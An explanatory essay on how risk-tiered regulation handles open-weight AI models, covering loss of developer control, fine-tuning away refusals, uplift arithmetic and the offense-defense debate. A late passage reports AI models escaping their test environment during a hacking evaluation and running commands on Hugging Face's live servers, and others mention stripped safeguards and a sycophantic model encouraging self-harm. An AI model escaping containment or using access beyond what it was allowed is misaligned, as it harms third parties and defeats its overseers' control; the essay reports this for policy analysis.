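# How risk-tiered regulation treats open-weight AI models and other capability-based hazards

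## Open weights, hazards and risk tiers

In risk-tiered regulation, legislators sort products, substances or activities into risk tiers by how dangerous they are and attach stricter duties to the more dangerous tiers. The same duties apply to everything in a tier. The European Union's AI Act applies this method to artificial intelligence, and some American states have begun to do the same.

Risk-tiered regulation fits AI awkwardly. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a cover letter or look for a way into a company's network, and its developer does not know beforehand which a given user will want. The danger may therefore come from what the model can do, regardless of the products people later build on it. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

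### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run the model on vast quantities of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Training compute, the usual measure of the effort, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

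All that expense produces a set of files, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Most people use AI models without handling the weights. They type a question into a website or app, which sends it to computers the developer controls and returns an answer. Businesses can also use an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests. If people can use a model only in these ways and the developer keeps the weights, it is a closed model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People can use it without an internet connection, and the developer may never know they are using it.

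Some services fall between open and closed release, letting customers adapt a closed model without ever receiving its weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer such as the Chinese company Moonshot can also publish a model's weights and still sell access to its own hosted copy. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", and most published models do not qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without the data and the training code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or find out what it learned from. They can still use the weights to change what it does, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the most important component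 for governance.

### What a developer loses on publication

The developer of a closed model stands between the model and everyone who uses it. It can:

- keep records of requests and search them for signs of misuse;
- check who its customers are, and ban those who break the rules;
- repair a safeguard (any measure that makes a model harder to misuse) for all users at once, as soon as someone finds a way around it;
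- withdraw the model.

Zhang (2026) gives much the same list in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and says that developers lose these powers when the weights become public. A developer that also hosts the model keeps them over its own service, but not over copies that others have downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing website. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI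 could have released a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the original could have kept it.

Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person will find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible in a fairly strict sense, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it at any time.

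Safeguards are hard to keep in place for the same reason. Some sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Developers train others into the weights, above all a tendency to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or how to draft contracts, and it can also teach the model to stop refusing. Researchers have tried to make models resist such tampering. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo safeguards built with the fine-tuning methods available in 2025. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's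 safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them onerous.

Few users have the skill or the wish to strip a model's safeguards themselves, but they may not need either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can do it and repost the result for ordinary users to download. This admission deserves some weight because it runs against the commercial interest of Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune or even to run, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. An ordinary user of a stripped frontier model would still need the hardware to run it or somebody willing to host it.

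Closed models can also be misused or copied. Users find prompts that get past the refusals, and some fine-tuning services have let customers override safeguards on hosted models. Thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Even when none of this happens, other developers catch up. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match what closed models could already do. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026. Keeping a model closed therefore gives its developer control over that model, but only delays when others can get a similar ability without that control.

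### What open weights are good for

The power to withdraw a model is also a risk for customers who depend on it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department shut off worldwide access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about cyber risk. Until access returned on July 1, a business that had built its product on either model could only switch to another. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses this episode to argue for open models. If a company runs downloaded weights on its own machines, nobody else can cut off its access, change the model or retire the version it depends on.

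Private hosting matters most to organizations with sensitive data. A hospital that runs its own copy sends no patient records to an outside company. Small models can also work without a network. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model stored on the phone. Others can adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. This helps people whom large developers have little commercial reason to serve, such as speakers of languages with few written texts.

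Open models are also cheap to use. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Attackers would also pay less. List prices somewhat understate the cost of open models, because an organization that hosts its own copy must pay for hardware and staff. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

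Some research on how models represent information internally requires access to the weights, which no hosted service gives. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. New firms can compete without first raising the money to train a model from scratch, so fewer decisions about the technology rest with a handful of companies. Open weights sometimes help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, although a critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change tactics within a week, as attackers do.

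How far these benefits justify a release depends on the model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. In the report, however, Bengio and colleagues make this claim only about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even then say it depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. For the most capable models, which Tse and colleagues are writing about, the report leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

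### Hazards of use and hazards of capability

Regulators distinguish between two senses of "dangerous": hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, a definition that Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes from an international safety standard. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, makes the same distinction in its 2021 risk lexicon. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk is much greater on the floor of a nursery than on a high shelf.

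With AI, it also matters where the hazard comes from. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants and the model marks down women, the harm comes from the use the employer chose. The same model would not harm applicants if it were used to summarize weather reports. A regulator can therefore write rules for employers that use hiring tools without restricting a weather service that uses the same model.

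A model that can plan and carry out an attack on a computer network poses a capability-based hazard, one that comes from what the model can do and exists before anyone chooses a particular use. Anyone who obtains the weights also obtains that ability. Security teams can use much the same ability to find holes in their own networks, so a rule against it would restrict defenders too. The eventual attacker, unlike the employer, is unknown to the regulator and already intends to break the law. To prevent the harm, the law has to put duties on someone earlier in the chain, most obviously the developer.

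How much risk a capability adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of attack would cause $1 billion in damage and has a 2 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $2 million a year. A new model then gives some would-be attackers uplift, and the chance rises to 3 in 1,000. The absolute risk, or total expected loss, is now $3 million a year. The marginal risk, which is what the release adds to a stated baseline, is $1 million a year if the baseline is the world just before the release. If an equally capable model had already been available for download and had raised the chance to 3 in 1,000, the same release would have a marginal risk of about zero.

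### The four parts of a tiered rule

Any tiered rule has to settle four matters. The right-hand column of the table gives them for an invented law on hacking ability.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented law |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting variable | Which property decides the tier | How many steps of a 30-step simulated break-in the model completes unaided |
| Threshold | The value at which stricter duties begin | 20 steps |
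| Duty | What the responsible party must do | Verify customers, monitor for attacks, suspend offenders within a day |
| Enforcement | What happens if it does not | A regulator inspects the records, fines the developer and can order the model withdrawn |

The invented law sorts models by measured capability, but a law could use other criteria. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish rules triggered by how someone uses a model, by a property of the model such as its training compute, or by a characteristic of the company that develops it, such as spending more than a set amount on research. They favor the last. All of these triggers are proxies for the danger itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that, since laws routinely use proxies, but they ask how closely a proxy tracks the legislator's concern. A rough proxy may be good enough if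 crossing the threshold only leads to closer scrutiny, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives training compute this function. Companies also write similar rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities and the measures they trigger. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

Suppose two developers each have a model that completes 22 steps. The first sells access to a closed model and can do everything the invented law requires. The second has published its weights. Sorting its model into a tier is no harder, and may be easier, because the regulator can download a copy and run the test itself, though it should also test what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning. But the developer would have trouble meeting the duty that comes with the tier, because it has no list of the people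 who downloaded the model, no record of what they ask it and no account to suspend. Tse and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted an existing framework to open weights. The framework's measures for the middle risk tier were identity checks on users, limits on the hosted model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy it. All three assume that the developer still controls access.

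Enforcement is also harder because the regulator has no records to inspect, and an order to withdraw the model would take down the developer's download page but leave existing copies running. License terms do not solve this problem. Meta's license for its open-weight models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. The regulator can still fine the developer, but the person who removed the model's refusals may live in a second country and the person who carried out the attack in a third. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible for the harm.

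## The argument that everything is dangerous

A common objection to regulating models for their capabilities is that almost everything has dangerous capabilities. A kitchen knife can kill, and shops sell one to any adult who asks. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Every useful general-purpose tool can cause serious harm.
2. The law does not restrict such tools for what they could do. It restricts harmful uses and particular products.
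3. An AI model is such a tool.
4. Therefore the law should govern the uses of AI, and leave models and their release alone.

If this argument is right, a risk tier for dangerous models is a mistake however carefully legislators define it, and a developer should need no more permission to publish weights than to publish a textbook.

### Motors, pens and emails

Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, gave a well-known version of this argument to a US Senate forum in 2023. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* separates technologies, which have many uses, from applications, which people build for a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology and a blender is an application. Nobody can say much about whether motors in general are safe, but an inspector can list the ways a blender might hurt someone.

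Ng used the motor example again in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor later vetoed. He wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the same motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made the manufacturer liable for the bomb, he argued, manufacturers would shut down or sell only motors too weak to be useful, and patients would lose their dialysis machines. In TIME he added that makers of computers and pencils cannot guarantee that no customer will use their products to hack into a bank or write something illegal.

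In the Senate statement, Ng also objects to sorting models by training compute, which he compares to rating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. Ng grants that the bigger one can do more damage, but either could drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone, so he considers both horsepower and training compute poor measures of risk. He does want risk tiers for applications, with stricter duties for those that could kill people or that reach many people. For example, a chatbot with 100 million users would face more scrutiny than a research project with 100 users.

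Jeremy Howard, whose research helped establish how developers train language models, focuses more on who is to blame. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he writes that anyone may build a computer or make paper without having to ensure that people use it only for good. In his view, a user who commits a crime is responsible for it, and the toolmaker is responsible only if it was negligent or contributed clearly and directly to the harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the same argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, using a hammer as its example.

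Howard's other argument does not depend on models being harmless, and it implies that restriction is most worrying when they are most dangerous. He thinks the only sure way to stop people misusing a general-purpose model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow service instead. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this will give the few companies with full access, and anyone who steals the weights, enormous power over everyone else.

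The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give technical support for this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. Biology is similar, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses outside the model, such as in email scanners. They make an exception for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

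### Tools that the law does restrict

The first premise is true in a weak sense, because one can imagine a path from any tool to a disaster. The motor in Ng's guided bomb is only one of many parts, and a bomb maker who took it from a washing machine would still need the explosive and the guidance system. The phrase "can cause serious harm" applies both to the motor and to a tool that supplied those other parts, even though their contributions to the bomb are very different.

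The second premise, about what the law restricts, holds for many tools. Almost any adult can buy a knife or a motor. Libraries lend chemistry books, and search engines find similar information in seconds. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed restricted use, consistent with the premise, and covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

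Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, fits the premise less well. The US government did try to restrict it because it could hide criminals' communications from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, officials imposed export controls, proposed a compulsory back door for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The premise was therefore false for years as a description of the law, though it looks rather good as advice to lawmakers.

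The argument fails on both counts for explosives and pathogens. Governments commonly license explosives dealers and track laboratories that hold the deadliest germs, and few people want this to stop. A stick of dynamite harms nobody in its crate, and its owner may only want to clear a tree stump, but the law restricts it because a different owner could use it to hurt people. Dynamite also changed how governments treat people who don't own it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the terrorism that followed its invention spurred the growth of FBI surveillance.

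A defender of the argument could answer that a pathogen sample is too specialized to count as a general tool. Dynamite is harder to exclude, since miners, quarry workers and tunnel builders have all relied on it. In any case, more people lose something when a tool with many good uses is restricted, but those uses don't make its worst use any less harmful.

Four things seem to separate the knife from the pathogen: how much harm one misuse does, how many people can commit it, how likely they are to succeed without being stopped, and whether they need the tool to do that much harm. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of the harm a restriction could prevent if it kept the tool from everyone who would misuse it. All the figures in this table are invented.

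| | Kitchen knife | Pathogen sample |
|---|---|---|
| People able and willing to misuse it | 10,000 | 5 |
| Share whom nobody would stop in time | 80% | 50% |
| Victims per misuse | 1 | 100,000 |
| Share with no good substitute | 5% | 100% |
| Victims the restriction would spare | 400 | 250,000 |

Far more people could misuse a knife than a pathogen, but most of them would find another weapon if knives were restricted. Restricting knives would also burden every household that cooks, while restricting pathogens would burden only some laboratories. A country could therefore reasonably restrict pathogens but not knives without being inconsistent.

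A ban on motors or chemistry books would stop hardly anyone, because substitutes are easy to find. Encryption was useful to criminals, but if it had been restricted, they could have obtained it from programmers abroad while law-abiding businesses made do with a weaker kind. Explosives let one person kill many, and the alternatives are mostly less effective or harder to make.

Howard's preferred remedy, liability for the user, also suits knives better than hazards that can harm thousands of people. Liability applies only after the harm, and although it deters people who fear prison or bankruptcy, some attackers do not expect to survive. A court can order compensation for a few victims, but no defendant could pay a hundred thousand.

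### Whether a model is like a motor

Ng's horsepower comparison is a stronger objection to regulating models by training compute than by tests of capability. Unlike a motor of any size, a model may be able to supply the planning and some of the expertise for an attack, and evaluators can test for that directly instead of inferring it from the model's size. His proposal to sort applications by reach also has a gap. Reach makes sense for disinformation, where the harm grows with the audience, but it would miss a criminal who runs a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network, because that application has only one user.

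The phishing example shows that developers cannot build a model that helps only honest people, but not that all models are equally dangerous in dishonest hands. Risk depends on context, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist, but one model can still pose a much greater hazard than another. They appear to accept this, because they want testers to look for early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces.

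Narayanan and Kapoor also name monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models, since developers cannot monitor private copies. An investigator who can see hundreds of requests from one account is more likely to recognize a fraudster than a model that sees only one request. So even if their thesis is correct, release still affects risk, because outside monitoring matters more when the model itself cannot tell good users from bad. In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

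Generality also complicates the conclusion that law should govern uses, because someone has to identify those uses. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which might help with health care one day and space exploration the next (testimony recorded by openparliament.ca). He called regulating uses one by one a "losing game of whac-a-mole" for the more extreme risks.

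*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same generality but reaches the opposite conclusion, that regulation should target uses. A single model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and each use raises different concerns. A rule that covers all of them can refer only to what they share, such as the model's size or training compute, so it will be broad but shallow. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that testing a model before release does not solve this problem, because the tester would have to foresee tools that do not yet exist. It proposes continuously evaluating systems in use, which requires someone able to observe them.

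Both sides can be right about different harms. Rules on use suit employers and lenders, whom a regulator can identify. But breaking into networks and making bioweapons are already crimes, so a further rule against using AI for them would add little. Regulating use would mostly leave these harms to criminal law, which has to deter people who have already decided to break it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based laws can be more onerous than model-based ones. Businesses that use AI bear the compliance costs first, and some will then decide not to adopt it, which hurts developers too.

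Howard responds to the problem of generality by arguing that a model can cause harm only when someone runs it in a working system. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes release, which means handing over the weights and code, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. Howard would regulate deployment, including inside the developer's own company, but not release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this some indirect support by observing that an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses to produce an answer, so the weights alone do not determine what the system can do.

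Howard is right about the order of events, but dynamite is also inert until someone lights it. Governments control who may have it because no inspector will be present when it is used. Rules on deployment work best when the regulator can find the deployer. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would concentrate on companies that sell access to models, since they can see accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of queries. They see none of this when someone runs a private copy. A criminal with a private copy would ignore a rule on deployment, though the rule would still bind a hospital that hosts its own.

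Harm can also occur without a malicious user. Stout describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking skills. The models exploited several previously unknown software flaws and ran commands on Hugging Face's live servers. Howard's rule would cover this incident because he counts internal deployment as use. Ng's might not, because in his Senate statement he classes a system that a company is still testing, and has not yet offered to any user, as technology, which he thinks the government should leave alone. Howard and Ng could therefore disagree about whether this incident involved "use", even though both favor regulating it.

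### How much danger is enough

The argument succeeds against a regulator who shows only that a model could help with an attack, because a search engine could help too, and danger alone does not justify restriction. But a regulator might have better evidence that a particular release would let many more people do grave harm, that they have no ready substitute, and that the harm prevented would outweigh the drawbacks of restricting it. Someone making the argument could then respond only by disputing that evidence.

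In 2023, Ng himself disputed the evidence. He told the Senate to list the steps needed for a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply. His illustrative figures gave a 1 in 10 million chance of a rogue AI causing human extinction within a century, though he admitted that his assumptions were debatable. But anyone who accepts this method also accepts that a high enough probability would matter, and cannot infer that probability from the comparison with motors.

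Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also treat regulation as a question of degree. They agree that AI could be misused, but argue that a government measure needs stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They doubt that the benefits of restricting models would outweigh the drawbacks, largely because restrictions would not work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals catch up within months. They would rather put effort into defenses that help whatever the source of an attack, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

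This is the substitutes test applied to AI, and its result depends on facts that can change. A restriction would achieve more if the capability lag grew from months to years. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run even now.

Ng also allows exceptions. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he opposed the US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and rejected any comparison of the model with a bomb, but he thought Anthropic's own limits on using it for hacking or bioweapons seemed well justified. About two weeks earlier, in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), he had accepted an executive order that invited developers to share their most advanced models with the government voluntarily. He expected AI that finds software flaws to benefit defenders most eventually, but he considered attacks using models like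 Anthropic's Mythos "a legitimate risk" until defenders had time to fix the flaws. In the same letter, he complained that many American states require hundreds of hours of training for professional hair braiders to prevent the occasional case of lice or infection, a rule he would rather abolish altogether.

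## Scale, speed and uplift as differences from other tools

A regulator who wants to treat AI models more strictly than knives or motors has to show what a model adds to an attacker's chances of success. The usual answer is scale, speed and uplift. These are separate properties, though people often conflate them. A tool can have one without the others, and a defense that works against one may do nothing against another.

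### Attempts, pace and skill

Scale is the number of attempts one person can make and what each attempt costs. A fraudster who phones victims himself might make forty calls a day. Software that talks to victims for him could make thousands, even if it is no more persuasive than he is. Large numbers of attempts also exhaust defenders. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, and according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it.

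Speed can mean the pace of an attack, from the first step to the damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of attacks that take minutes instead of weeks and end before human defenders can respond. Speed can also mean how fast a capability spreads compared with the time defenders need to prepare. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the capability lag of open-weight models as preparation time. A very fast attack fails if the network's owner has already fixed the flaw, while a slow one can still be disastrous if thousands of people learn to carry it out before anyone has a defense.

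In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders extra time by limiting its Mythos model to a small group of organizations, which could look for software flaws before attackers had anything similar. The R Street Institute reports that within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. Their task was easier than Mythos's because they knew which software was worth searching, but attackers could have used the same information.

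Uplift also comes in two kinds. Novice uplift lets a beginner do what experts could already do, which adds to the number of capable people without making the worst possible attack any worse. Expert uplift lets an expert do something that was previously beyond any expert, so it can make the worst attack worse even if only a few people benefit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about novice uplift in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) because he thinks the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. The people who most want to kill strangers mostly lack the skill or discipline. A model that guided them through the work would remove that protection. He adds that experts might become able to cause even greater destruction.

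*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Safety frameworks therefore have to specify whose uplift they mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that bases its weapons threshold on the help a model gives someone with no expertise in the subject, but its hacking threshold on the help it gives someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge.

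Which skill a person has improved also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) emphasizes the large gap between describing a dangerous design and making it work in the laboratory. A person can get much better at describing such designs with hardly any improvement in their ability to make them work.

### A simple model of expected harm

Scale and uplift can be put into one formula:

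expected harm per year = people who try × attempts each × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks from these four factors. All the numbers in the following example are invented, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage.

| Situation | People who try | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successes per year | Expected harm |
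|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $1 million |
| The model improves their chances | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 | $10 million |
| Cheap automation is added | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 200 | $200 million |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold rise in one and a twentyfold rise in another increase the harm two hundredfold, even though the number of attackers and the severity of each attack stay the same.

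A model may be able to raise an attack's chance of success tenfold by helping with only one step. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack then works 1 time in 1,000. A model that makes one step certain to work raises this to 1 in 100. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the probabilities of the steps of a network intrusion in this way. The same arithmetic limits uplift, because if the model cannot help with one of the steps, the attack cannot succeed more than 1 time in 10, however good the advice on the others. It therefore matters a great deal whether a model can teach laboratory skill.

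Publishing a model's weights can also change how many people attempt attacks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers have used the best closed models less than they might have because they feared the developer would be watching. He says GLM-5.2 removes that fear, since attackers can run it privately. So publishing weights could increase harm even if the model were no more capable than a closed one already on sale. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the expected harm by a number for the type of release: 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights. They chose these multipliers for illustration, and the evidence for this part of their calculation is weaker than the evidence on the overall cost of cybercrime.

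Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that few people would attempt a biological attack, because it could infect the attacker, takes months of patience and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. He accepts that this may protect the public for a while, but he doesn't want to rely on it, since motives change and a single attacker could be enough.

Murray and colleagues combined estimates from cybersecurity experts with estimates simulated by language models and found no single factor that AI increases most. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The estimates are judgments rather than counts of attacks, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Still, the results make it hard to defend a policy that counts only help for beginners as "uplift".

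### How much defense cancels the rise

Defenders can reduce any of the factors, for example by blocking some of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If AI raises the number of successes from 1 a year to 10, defenders must block 90% of them to get back to 1. If AI raises it to 200, they must block 99.5%, because blocking 90% would still leave 20 a year. In general, to cancel an n-fold increase, defenders can let through at most 1 in n.

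Defenders can also limit the harm from each successful attack. For example, a hospital with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom, though backups will not stop thieves from publishing its patient records.

The formula also leaves out time, so it doesn't count the harm that a fast-spreading capability does before a good defense is ready. If a defense that blocks 99.5% of attacks takes six months to install, 100 attacks succeed in the meantime, compared with an expected half of one before.

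The formula also misses one advantage that software defenders have. Once they patch a flaw, every attempt that relies on it fails, so twenty attempts are no better than one. But attackers can still target organizations that have not installed the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns such organizations and assumes that more vulnerabilities exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If that is right, attackers have lacked labor more than opportunities, and cheap automation supplies that labor.

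### Which harms change

Capable models could put mass-casualty biological attacks and autonomous cyber intrusion within reach of many more people. The biological risk remains a forecast, because nobody is known to have carried out such an attack with a model's help. Autonomous intrusion has developed faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish. By August, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. On December 2, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network on their own.

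AI models mainly make it easier to commit fraud and to create fake intimate images. Scammers impersonated relatives and bosses long before software could clone a voice, and anyone skilled with photo-editing software could put a person's face on a naked body. Bengio and colleagues report that many of the tools are now free or cheap, can be used anonymously and require no technical skill. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them.

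Fraud and fake images fall in the "cheaper" group, but in a year without a catastrophe they could easily do more total harm than biological misuse and computer intrusion. They also involve novice uplift, since a schoolchild who could never have faked a photograph by hand can now do it in a minute. They belong in a separate group because no single success kills thousands of people or shuts down a city's hospitals, so the harm depends mostly on the number of attempts.

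Models have so far barely changed some other harms, arguably including propaganda. In experiments, AI-written text changes people's minds about as well as text written by other people. But Bengio and colleagues note that distributing propaganda often costs more than writing it, and that AI produced only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Models would make propaganda cheaper if they could hold persuasive conversations with millions of people who had not sought them out. Nuclear weapons are a clearer example, because a model's advice can't replace enriched uranium.

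### Printing presses, the internet and malware

Older technologies also spread dangerous abilities, so comparing them with AI can test whether these groups describe anything new. The printing press made copies cheap and gave beginners written instructions. It helped libelers and forgers, but a reader who followed a recipe and failed could not ask the book what had gone wrong. Amodei's main concern about biology is that a model could answer such questions for weeks, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer.

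The internet comes closer to AI in scale and speed. One person can email millions, and a dangerous file can reach every continent in seconds. People can also get advice online, but usually from another person, who may refuse or call the police. Amodei recalls that in 2023 skeptics thought a search engine already provided everything a model could tell a bioweapon maker. He replies that some key steps and much of the practical know-how were never available that way. If he is right, the internet made many harms easier to cause without giving most people the ability to make mass-casualty biological weapons.

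Ready-made malware is the hardest test of the claim that AI models differ from other tools. A buyer with little skill can use it to attack thousands of machines within minutes, and computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s. Novice uplift, scale and speed therefore all predate capable AI models. However, traditional malware mostly does what its programmer planned and stops working when defenders recognize it or fix the flaw it uses, whereas a capable model can examine a failed attempt and try something else. Bengio and colleagues describe an early combination of the two, in which experimental malware requests new code from an AI service as it runs so that antivirus software will not recognize it.

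A model that can break into networks autonomously gives attackers a new capability only when the target is defended well enough that the attack would previously have required a skilled team. Against a neglected network, it mostly lowers the price of an attack that anyone could already buy.

### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders can use much the same abilities as attackers, so giving everyone a better model could reduce harm as well as increase it. Researchers call this the question of the offense-defense balance, a term from military studies for how much each side must invest to win.

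On July 24, 2026, twenty-five organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks, and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws.

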